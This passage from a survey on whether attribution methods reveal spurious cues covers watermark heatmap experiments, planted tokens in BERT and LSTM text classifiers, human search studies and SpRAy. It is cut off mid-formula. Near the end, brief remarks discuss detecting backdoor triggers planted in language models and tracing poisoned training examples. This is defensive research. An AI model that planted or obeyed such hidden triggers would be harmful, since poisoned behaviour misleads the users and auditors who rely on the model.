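The repository of Sapienza University of Rome lists no Scopus citations for the paper by Cardozo and colleagues, though it may have citations that Scopus, a database of academic literature, doesn't cover. There seems to be no published extension of their method.

Some later work makes similar comparisons without a trained detector. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) makes heatmaps of the same images from a cue-reliant model and a clean one, then measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between the heatmaps. It treats a larger distance as a sign that the attribution method could expose the cue. Like CCM, it doesn't compare clean models with each other. The distance also grows if one model has larger gradients, even when both heatmaps mark the same places.

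*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) is closer to what an auditor needs. Its method computes a gradient-based score for each example and applies a threshold to pick out those affected by a planted cue. This indicates which class the cue belongs to, so an investigator would know which heatmaps to examine first. The method detected the cue classes and the affected datasets 79% of the time. In datasets with one cue class, it correctly identified about 83% of the other classes as cue-free. The paper describes the method as conservative about false positives, but if these rates held for datasets with ten classes, one of which had a cue, it would produce about two false alarms for every cue class it found.

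## Cat and dog photographs with a watermark the model may or may not use

The trained detector may have detected a network's exposure to a cue rather than its reliance on it. *Feature salience* helps separate these by including networks that learned to tell cats from dogs on photographs where a watermark was equally common in both classes. Their heatmaps mark the watermark nearly as strongly as those of networks that rely on it. *Feature salience* concludes that attribution depends mainly on how conspicuous a feature is, whatever the model has learned. The evidence for false alarms is strong, but the heatmaps contain somewhat more information about reliance than the paper's main figure suggests.

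### Three training sets

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark. In the second, half of each have one, and in the third, none do. The watermark is a light, translucent logo with some text, always near the top of the picture, and covers about 12% of the image. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version. These are called cue-reliant, balanced and unexposed networks below, respectively.

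They then tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Networks | Test: watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
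| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unexposed | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops predicting the class, which is evidence that the networks rely on the watermark. They also use the animals, because a network that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the first test set and 0.5 on the second.

The balanced networks do equally well on all three test sets, so the watermark hardly affects how well they separate the classes. The unexposed networks do worse when watermarks appear, so the watermark changes some of their outputs, and a heatmap that marks it isn't necessarily a false alarm. The balanced networks are therefore the better comparison.

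### Features that help a model without predicting the label

A balanced network could still benefit from using the watermark. Where the logo covers a dog's ear, the pixels mix ear and logo, and a network that recognises the logo can subtract it. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps a model clean up one that is related.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example. Let s be the signal the model needs and d a disturbance unrelated to it. The model receives two inputs:

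x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The model recovers the signal s exactly by calculating x₁ − x₂. If s is 3 and d is 5, it receives x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 5 and answers 3. The two weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient method gives both inputs equal importance, although x₂ alone says nothing about s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical case in which a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still need the patient's age because normal blood pressure depends on it.

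Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should mark a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that only features statistically related to the label should count as important, even if other features influence the model. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) among the methods that mark suppressors. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), attribution methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a feature like the hospital tag that shares a hidden cause with the label.

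The important question for an audit is whether the model's answer changes when the cue appears or disappears. Changing x₂ alone changes the answer, so the attribution correctly shows that the model uses x₂ in its calculation. But a change in the disturbance affects both x₁ and x₂, and the answer stays at 3. Similarly, pasting a watermark onto a photograph wouldn't change the answer of a network that subtracts it perfectly. *Feature salience* warns that an investigator who took the heatmap as proof of a defect might try to correct this network and make it worse.

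Gjølbye and colleagues propose a remedy called PatternLocal. It starts with a simple linear explanation, such as LIME's, and replaces each feature's weight with a score based on how the feature varies with the linear model's output in similar training examples. In the example above, x₂ then scores zero because d is unrelated to s. A drawback for auditing is that PatternLocal can mark a tag the model ignores if the tag tends to appear alongside bone changes that the model uses.

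### Four possible reasons for marking the watermark

The researchers made two versions of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area, or RIW:

RIW = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels)

The calculation uses absolute values, as Attr% did in the bird experiments. An RIW of 1 means the area scores no higher than the rest of the picture. Since the watermark's pixels make up about 12% of the image, an RIW of 2 corresponds to an Attr% of about 24%.

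The paper compares four main hypotheses about what drives these scores.

| Hypothesis | Why the watermark would score highly | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | It predicted the class in training | RIW is much higher for cue-reliant networks, even on photographs without the watermark, because its absence suggests a cat |
| Suppression | The network uses it to clean up other pixels | RIW is much higher for balanced networks than for unexposed ones |
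| Novelty | The network has never seen it | RIW is high only for unexposed networks, on photographs with the watermark |
| Visual salience | It is bright and has sharp edges | RIW is high for all networks, on photographs with the watermark |

Only the first cause would make an attribution method useful for finding spurious cues. The paper also allows for a combination of causes or some other cause.

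### What the five methods marked

The researchers tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation. For comparison, they calculated RIW for two images produced without a network. One was the photograph itself, with brightness treated as importance. The other was the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours.

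The table gives the average RIW on photographs with the watermark, for cats and dogs together.

| Method | Cue-reliant networks | Balanced networks | Unexposed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
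| Photograph itself (no network) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, the five methods all average between about 1.0 and 1.2. Visual salience fits these results best, because every method marks the watermark for every kind of network. Novelty also seems to contribute, since the unexposed networks have the highest scores.

In the paper's results, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explains 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the network is cue-reliant or balanced explains only 2% to 3%. Training explains 8% to 31% when the unexposed networks are included, but this does not help an investigator, because the networks that never saw the watermark score higher than those that rely on it.

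The 3% figure understates how informative the heatmaps are. Half of the photographs behind it have no watermark, and the large difference between the two halves counts as variation that training doesn't explain. Among photographs with the watermark, training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, judging by the paper's averages and standard errors. On these photographs, cue-reliant networks score roughly 0.6 to 1 standard deviations higher than balanced ones. Someone guessing from one photograph's RIW which of these two kinds of network produced it would be right about 62% to 69% of the time. This is probably a little high, because the researchers first averaged each photograph's score over five networks, which reduces the noise.

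The results were similar when the watermark appeared in a random position in each photograph. The AUROC of the cue-reliant networks again fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the methods again marked the watermark for all three kinds of network. This is further evidence against informativeness. When the position is fixed, the methods should also mark the empty space for cue-reliant networks, but they barely did. Grad-CAM, which usually marked the empty space in the textbook's experiment, was not among the methods tested.

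### Edges, brightness and inverted colours

The heatmaps look much like the output of the Laplace filter, and the RIW scores for balanced networks are close to the filter's. This similarity alone doesn't prove that the heatmaps don't depend on the network. Convolutional networks respond to edges too, so an accurate heatmap could resemble an edge map.

The resemblance also depends on the pictures. Gjølbye and colleagues report that edge filters outperformed more advanced attribution methods on the *XAI-TRIS* test images (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), which contain simple shapes with sharp outlines. The filters failed in Gjølbye and colleagues' examples of brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges.

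A better test of the methods is to reverse the numbers that represent light and dark. Normally, 0 stands for the darkest value and 1 for the lightest. The researchers swapped these and trained new networks, which performed almost the same as before. The photographs contained the same information, and the cue-reliant networks still depended on the watermark. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for cue-reliant and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark more strongly.

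The reversal probably happens because some methods multiply a pixel's score by its value, or by its difference from a baseline. With a baseline of zero, a light watermark gets a large multiplier under the normal encoding and a small one when the encoding is reversed. So an arbitrary choice about how to store the image can determine whether a heatmap reveals the cue. If the engineer uses one of these methods on her knee X-rays, she can reduce this risk by making heatmaps with both a black and a white baseline.

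### Photographs made lighter or darker

A second experiment used lightness, a cue that affects the whole picture. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and adjusted them all to a standard lightness distribution. For the cue-reliant networks, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. For the balanced networks, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. They trained a third group only on the standard photographs.

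The cue-reliant networks had an AUROC of 0.97 on photographs with the cue. This fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, a much larger drop than with the watermark.

The networks received each photograph as separate hue, lightness and saturation channels. The researchers measured how much importance each method gave to the lightness channel relative to the average of the three. Every method except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones. This happened whichever data the network had trained on, even when it relied on darkness. The pattern can't reflect the cue's value to the network, because a dark picture was as strong a sign of an animal as a light one was of a vehicle.

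Deconvolution was closer to what an auditor would want, giving lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened photographs when the network was cue-reliant and showing no noticeable difference for the other networks. Training also affected the results of some other methods, especially LRP-αβ, whose gap between light and dark photographs was wider when the network was cue-reliant. But these differences would be hard to see in practice because an ordinary heatmap combines the channels and shows only locations.

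### What a mark over the watermark is worth

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model relies on the hospital tag, and then sees colour over the tag in one heatmap. If the heatmap is right about two-thirds of the time, as the estimate for the watermark suggests, she should now put the chance at about 18%. This assumes that the alternative is a model that saw the tag in training and learned to ignore it. If the model might never have seen the tag, the colour is even weaker evidence. In the 2022 X-ray experiments, the heatmaps of clean models also seemed to highlight the tag, but the similarity measure made this hard to interpret.

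A false alarm can still lead to a discovery if it draws the engineer's attention to the tag and she then runs a counterfactual test. LRP's best-known success was revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. It may have worked partly in this way, since the same method with the same settings also marks a watermark that a network has no reason to use. But a method that mostly highlights bright, sharp-edged objects shows the engineer little that she couldn't see in the X-rays themselves, and she may waste time testing every label and metal implant.

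A cue that doesn't stand out is the more serious problem for her. The results with reversed colours and darkened photographs show that a method can give a feature less importance even though the model relies on it. So an unmarked area is poor evidence that the model isn't using anything there, particularly if the cue is faint or covers the whole picture.

### How far the findings apply

Taking absolute values could hide a difference between the networks. For a cue-reliant network, the watermark is evidence for "dog", so the watermark's scores in a heatmap for "dog" should be mostly positive. For a balanced network, positive and negative scores might largely cancel out. Absolute values discard the sign, which many heatmaps show with two colours.

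Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, kept the signs of the attribution scores and got a more encouraging result. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and varied the share of zebra photographs that had a watermark. They then divided each test photograph into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and averaged the LRP scores within each part, so positive and negative scores cancelled out. They ranked the parts by the size of the average. The watermark clearly stood out once about 15% of the training zebras had one, while accuracy changed little until the share exceeded 25%. All the test photographs had watermarks, so the change in rank must have come from differences between the networks and not from how conspicuous the watermark was.

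This is good evidence that attribution can track what a network has learned, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Hinns and Martens didn't train networks on watermarks that were equally common in both classes, and they told the segmentation software to look for a watermark. Computing signed scores for the networks in *Feature salience* would directly test whether the cancellation explains the difference.

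The cue-reliant networks in *Feature salience* also used the animals, and the watermark predicted the class only 80% of the time. Some hospital cues probably work like this, but the heatmaps might differ more if the networks depended only on the watermark. If the watermark covers part of the animal, some of the importance in that area belongs to the animal.

The researchers tested one small type of network for each study and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They argue that tuning a method usually requires knowing the correct answer, which an auditor does not have. The defaults are therefore a fair test of ordinary use, but a less fair test of the methods at their best.

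SmoothGrad was not among the five methods, but it did well in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025). They used about 45,000 brain scans. In their simplest tests, they trained networks to predict measurements that depended on a single known region. SmoothGrad consistently located the right regions, while LRP often marked unrelated ones and seemed especially sensitive to image contrast. On ordinary photographs the ranking was reversed, and LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. The engineer therefore can't assume that a method will perform the same on knee images as on photographs of cats and dogs. Siegel and colleagues also didn't test whether conspicuous objects cause false alarms, so SmoothGrad could still mark a tag that her model ignores.

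Nobody seems to have published a reply to *Feature salience* or a replication of it. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports better results with a different comparison, which measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a prediction in models that take both. A planted marker in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. By looking for unusual shares, the method flagged all the predictions that relied on a planted image cue and 73.8% of those that relied on a planted text cue, with no false alarms on inputs without a cue. The test set was small, with at most 15 inputs per group. Inputs without a cue also can't show whether the method would raise a false alarm over a marker that the model detects but doesn't use.

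Comparing the model with one trained on balanced data addresses that problem more directly, because a conspicuous object should score highly for both. Achara and colleagues do this by dividing images into regions and ranking the regions by importance for three models: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute that may be acting as a shortcut, such as sex. A region may contain the cue if it matters more to the examined model than to the balanced one and also helps to predict the attribute. The engineer could use the hospital that each X-ray came from as the attribute. She wouldn't need to know about the tag, but the archive would have to record the hospital, and she would have to suspect that it matters.

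## Text classifiers with planted words

Attributions for text are easier to read than heatmaps of images because each score belongs to a word or part of a word. If a film review classifier relies on an actor's name, the explanation can highlight the name. But most words in a review look normal there, so a reader can see the spurious word highlighted and not suspect it. Researchers have tested much more thoroughly whether methods highlight planted words than whether anyone notices them.

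### Invented tokens in reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens (words or pieces of words) in three public datasets. SST2 contains short texts from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens, and IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long. The third dataset contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them labelled toxic.

They used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, a single token determines the label, "#0" for label 0 and "#1" for label 1. In the second, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token appears in the same text. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. The last two imitate cues like "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the 3 means little without the other words in the right order.

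To plant a cue, the researchers copied random examples from a dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match the cue. These copies made the dataset 20% larger. The original examples kept their labels, so a model still had to learn sentiment or toxicity, whereas the bird networks were trained only on scrambled labels. For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some original examples, so that that token alone would not predict the label.

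They then checked whether the models relied on the cue, using a test set in which every example had it. Models trained with the cue got at least 99.7% right, and models trained on the original data got 50%. On the ordinary test sets, the cue lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have seen almost nothing wrong.

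### How high the planted tokens ranked

Each attribution method ranks the tokens of a text by score. Bastings and colleagues measured how many planted tokens came at the top:

precision@k = (number of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

Here k is the number of tokens in the cue, which is 1 for the single-token cue and 2 for the others. The score is the average over all test examples. For a single token in a 20-token text, a random ranking would score 0.05. They also calculated the mean rank, which is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find every planted token.

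The models were BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets for some of the better versions of each method.

| Network and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
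| BERT: Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT: LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM: gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM: Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LSTM: LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The method that works best on BERT is one of the worst on the LSTM. Gradient times input finds the single token every time in the LSTM but less than 60% of the time in BERT. A method that finds a simple cue may also miss a harder one. On IMDB reviews with the LSTM, the score for gradient times input falls from 1.00 to 0.35 when the token is a cue only alongside another token. Each score comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

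A precision of 0.5 on a two-token cue often means that the method finds one token and misses the other. On toxic comments, for example, gradient length has a precision of 0.54 for the LSTM's token in context, but a reader would have to go 26 tokens down the list to find both. If an investigator sees only "#0" highlighted and runs a counterfactual test by adding it to other comments, the predictions won't change because the other token is missing, and she may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on a spurious cue.

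Settings that a user might leave at their defaults also affect whether a method finds the planted token. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the token's gradient is also a list, which the software must reduce to one score. Gradient length treats the list as a vector and uses its length. Averaging the numbers instead lets positive and negative values cancel out, so a gradient of 3 and −3 scores zero. With BERT on toxic comments, this change alone moves the single planted token from first place to between 43rd and 48th. The choice of baseline has a similar effect on Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of padding tokens, its precision for the single token is 0.79 in SST2 and 0.28 in IMDB.

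Bastings and colleagues recommend that developers plant the kind of cue they suspect and choose the attribution method that finds it best. Like the dry run that Zhou and colleagues propose for images, this requires a hypothesis about the kind of cue, but not the exact words.

### Articles in beer reviews

The made-up tokens were new to the vocabulary, but Zhou and colleagues planted a much less conspicuous cue in 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Nothing else predicted the label, and the model was over 97% accurate.

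They first examined attention, weights inside the model that determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions. A good attribution would have given nearly all of the weight to articles. In the first model, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

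In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones about 12.6%, so a reader could not have told which articles mattered. When the informative articles were in the first half, they averaged 15.9%, but their share varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points) that an investigator couldn't count on noticing them.

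Zhou and colleagues had more success with rationale models, in which one part selects a few words and the other classifies the text from those words alone. They tested two ways of training the selector and set it to pick between 7% and 15% of the words. In all but one setting, the selection was close to the best possible. The exception tended to pick the first few words of a review, though it still included some articles. When half of the articles were uninformative, the models still picked almost only articles, but they chose some uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially when the selector was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

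An unsuspecting reader might well notice that something is wrong when the words selected to explain a prediction about a beer are "the, the, the, the". But the setup made this result likely, because the random labels made words about taste useless for prediction, and the selection rates were close to the proportion of words in the text that were articles. A rationale model also explains only its own predictions, so an investigator who receives a finished classifier would have to train a new model, which might not rely on the same cue.

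### The same ranking with an odd word and an ordinary one

In all of these tests, the experimenter knows the planted words and looks up their scores. A reader who doesn't know them sees a list of words and has to pick out the one that shouldn't be there. Consider a film review classifier that makes a positive prediction for this sentence, with either "#0" or "cinematic" in the gap:

"a funny film with a superb cast and a memorable ___ ending"

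In each case, the word in the gap is a planted cue for positive reviews. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Rank | Score | Cue is an odd token | Cue is an ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | #0 | cinematic |
| 2 | 0.25 | superb | superb |
| 3 | 0.15 | funny | funny |
| 4 | 0.10 | memorable | memorable |
| 5–12 | 0.10 in total | all other words | all other words |

The method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 in both cases. In the earlier calculation, h (the chance that the method marks the cue) is the same, but r (the chance that the viewer recognises it as a problem) is very different. Almost anyone would ask why "#0" is at the top of the list. "Cinematic" looks like mild praise, and a viewer could take the list as evidence that the classifier works well. To object, the viewer would need to know that "cinematic" is about as common in bad reviews as in good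 ones, or wonder why it ranks above "superb".

Automated methods that use only the scores have the same problem. *DBR* (2025) proposes a way to train models to rely less on such cues, and it treats the highest-scoring tokens as the shortcuts. In the example, this would reduce the model's reliance on "cinematic" but could also reduce its reliance on "superb".

Real explanations can be even less clear because methods disagree about the same word. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who wondered whether the model relied on famous names couldn't tell from these results.

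### What people found when they searched

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted cues in IMDB reviews, trained BERT on the reviews, and tested people on the cues. In one version, they inserted one of six adjectives ("regular", "cinematic", "dramatic", "bizarre", "artistic" or "mysterious") into positive reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, they kept male pronouns in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative reviews, and replaced the other gendered pronouns with neutral ones.

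The participants were nine graduate students who had worked with similar models. The researchers told them that specific words were correlated with the labels in the training data, but not which words. The students therefore knew that there was a cue to find and roughly what kind, which an auditor usually doesn't know. In the dog experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, even the warned group was told only that the model might rely on spurious cues.

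Each student completed three tasks, each with a different kind of planted word and a different type of explanation. One type used Integrated Gradients to highlight words in the review. Another listed the training reviews that most influenced the prediction, and a third highlighted the influential words within those training reviews. For each task, the students saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could type in their own text to see how the model responded.

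| Explanation | Accuracy in naming the planted words | Average number of texts tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

The accuracy figures apparently give partial credit, since 3.7% corresponds to a third of one perfect answer when nine students use each explanation once. The 31.6% could therefore come from nearly all the students finding two of the six adjectives, which would be enough to alert an auditor, or from three finding everything and six finding nothing. The paper doesn't report the individual results, and with so few students the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could be due to chance.

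Several features of the study made discovery easier. The students looked only at reviews the model had misclassified, and most of these probably contained a planted word because the researchers had added the words to both positive and negative test reviews. A negative review classified as positive is also a strong hint that one of its highlighted words is misleading. Because the students could test their guesses by typing in words, their accuracy reflects this counterfactual testing as well as attribution. No group worked without explanations, so it's unclear how much the students could have found by testing alone.

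However, the method was not tested in its best form. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the numbers in each word's attribution, the same choice that performed so badly with gradients on BERT. A better version might have ranked the planted words higher, but it would not have made "dramatic" look any more out of place in a film review.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used attribution to look for cues that nobody had planted. They trained BERT to recognise hateful and offensive tweets. Earlier research had found that classifiers for this task give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. They computed attributions for the tweets BERT misclassified, excluded known terms of abuse, and listed the tokens that most often scored highly: the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Hiding one of these changed the prediction for 7% to 14% of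 the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

This is a real discovery of reliance on unexpected tokens, though the researchers already suspected the classifier of bias. It is less clear whether all of the tokens are spurious. "You" is common in insults, so a classifier may have a good reason to use it. A second list, from the highlighted training tweets, included "white" and "trash", which the paper calls seemingly irrelevant. Together they form a well-known insult, but the list hid this by showing only single words.

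In a more direct task with text, LIME's developers asked people to improve a classifier by removing words that did not seem to generalise, as *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes. The instructions again told people that some words were bad, so the task couldn't show whether anyone would have become suspicious unprompted.

People may also misread the highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that a word's length, the length of the sentence and practice with the task all affected how important people thought a word was to the model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length and found one for capital letters, even when the scores were random. Two equally important cues could therefore attract different amounts of attention.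 In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, participants complained that highlighted words were not enough without a reason, and one asked for a short note on why the words were relevant.

### A cue in three reviews out of a hundred

The students in the experiment saw ten reviews that were likely to contain a planted word. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticise this kind of selection because an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't select the affected texts. They propose a design for such tests but do not report one with participants.

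Idahl and colleagues compare two ways of planting words in SST2. Other researchers had earlier added "text" to positive sentences and "video" to negative ones at random positions. This produced sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", where a reader could spot the error without any attribution. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative example that contained "movie". The remaining sentences were all natural, but "movie" now predicted a positive label. On test sentences with the word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

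Fewer than 3.3% of the examples contained "movie". A reader would need to inspect about 90 randomly chosen explanations for a 95% chance of finding the defect, even if the method always marked the word and she always recognised the problem. Idahl and colleagues consider the defect easy to notice in the two affected examples they show, but they already knew the cue, and "movie" is an ordinary word in a film review.

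### Planted words in newer language models

The BERT and LSTM results are now mainly of historical interest, because both networks are far smaller than current language models and the best attribution method differed even between these two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, still calls the test by Bastings and colleagues important and says that evaluations with experts on real tasks remain rare.

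Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used more natural cues with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They put a "good" actor's name into some positive film reviews and a "bad" actor's name into some negative ones. When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, inserting the "bad" actor's name into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. Inserting the "good" actor's name into negative test reviews reduced it from 70% to 33%.

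They then compared the attribution scores of the "bad" actor with those of random names in the same 1,000 positive reviews. This tests whether a method highlights the cue more than a similar word that the model doesn't rely on, which Bastings and colleagues did not test. LIME and a new method, head-based token attribution, both separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) that push most strongly towards one label, and traces their effect back to individual words. It left a wider gap than LIME between the scores of the planted and random names, and it needs one pass through the model where LIME needed 3,000.

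These results show that attribution can identify an ordinary name as a cue in a language model, but the researchers knew which name to check. An auditor who inspected random reviews from similar data would need about 1,000 explanations for a 95% chance of seeing a cue that appears in 0.3% of reviews, even if the method were perfect and the auditor always recognised the cue. Random inspection can therefore miss a rare cue that does serious damage.

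*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested larger models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The planted rules were in the models' instructions, not their training data. Some rules had two triggers, either of which was enough to produce the answer. If one trigger gives a probability of 0.99 and both together give 0.9999, removing one lowers the probability by only about 0.01, so each trigger looks unimportant. On a log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the same change is a drop from 9.2 to 4.6. SHAP analysis recovered the interaction between the triggers in 89% to 100% of cases using log-odds, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 82% using probabilities. These figures again measure the recovery of known triggers.

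In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a version of BERT on hospital notes to predict whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. They wanted to stop it from using phrases that reveal the staff's plans, such as "likely home tomorrow", so they hid only those words in the training notes that had a high SHAP score and were also on their list of discharge-related terms. The retrained model made more cautious predictions, with better-calibrated probabilities. However, a cue missing from the list would have stayed in the notes, whatever its score.

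Investigators can do without a list by looking for words that are both influential and out of place. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores each token by its influence on the output and by how weakly it is related to the other words in the text. This should work for an attacker's trigger such as "sudo", a computer command, in an unrelated request. It is less promising for accidental cues such as "cinematic", which fits a film review and would score low for being out of place.

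*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a language model's bad output back to the training examples behind it, including some with the planted trigger "TY", but someone must first notice the bad output. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a tool for auditors that measures how sensitive a model's output is to each token. It supports the tool with illustrative examples and does not test whether auditors can use it to discover unknown cues. There seems to be no published experiment in which people used word attributions to look for an ordinary planted word in a large language model without knowing it was there.

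## Searching the heatmaps of a whole dataset for recurring patterns

An auditor who inspects heatmaps one at a time may need to look at hundreds before she finds one that shows the cue. Software can compute a heatmap for every input in a dataset and group similar heatmaps, so that she has only a few groups to inspect. This helps her find a cue only if the cue produces a recurring pattern in the heatmaps, and she still has to recognise that pattern as a problem.

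The best-known method of this kind for images is Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied it to photographs of horses, some of which had a copyright tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions.)

### The copyright tag

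The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public dataset of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag at the bottom or bottom left because they came from the same online collection. Nobody planted the tag, and it seems to have gone unnoticed when the benchmark was set up.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network that had already learned from a much larger collection of images. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others), at 80% and 82%, but only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. It failed to recognise a horse when the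 researchers cut the tag out of the photograph, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they added the tag.

### From a class of heatmaps to a few groups

SpRAy takes one class at a time. For the horses, it works like this:

1. The software makes a heatmap of every horse photograph with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores within each cell. Photographs of different shapes then become comparable.
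3. It links each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of photographs.
4. It looks for groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest.
5. A person inspects the groups and decides whether any of them shows a problem.

The fourth step uses a matrix W, in which wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j have a link and 0 if they don't. D is a diagonal matrix that contains each heatmap's number of links. The software calculates the eigenvalues of

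L = D − W

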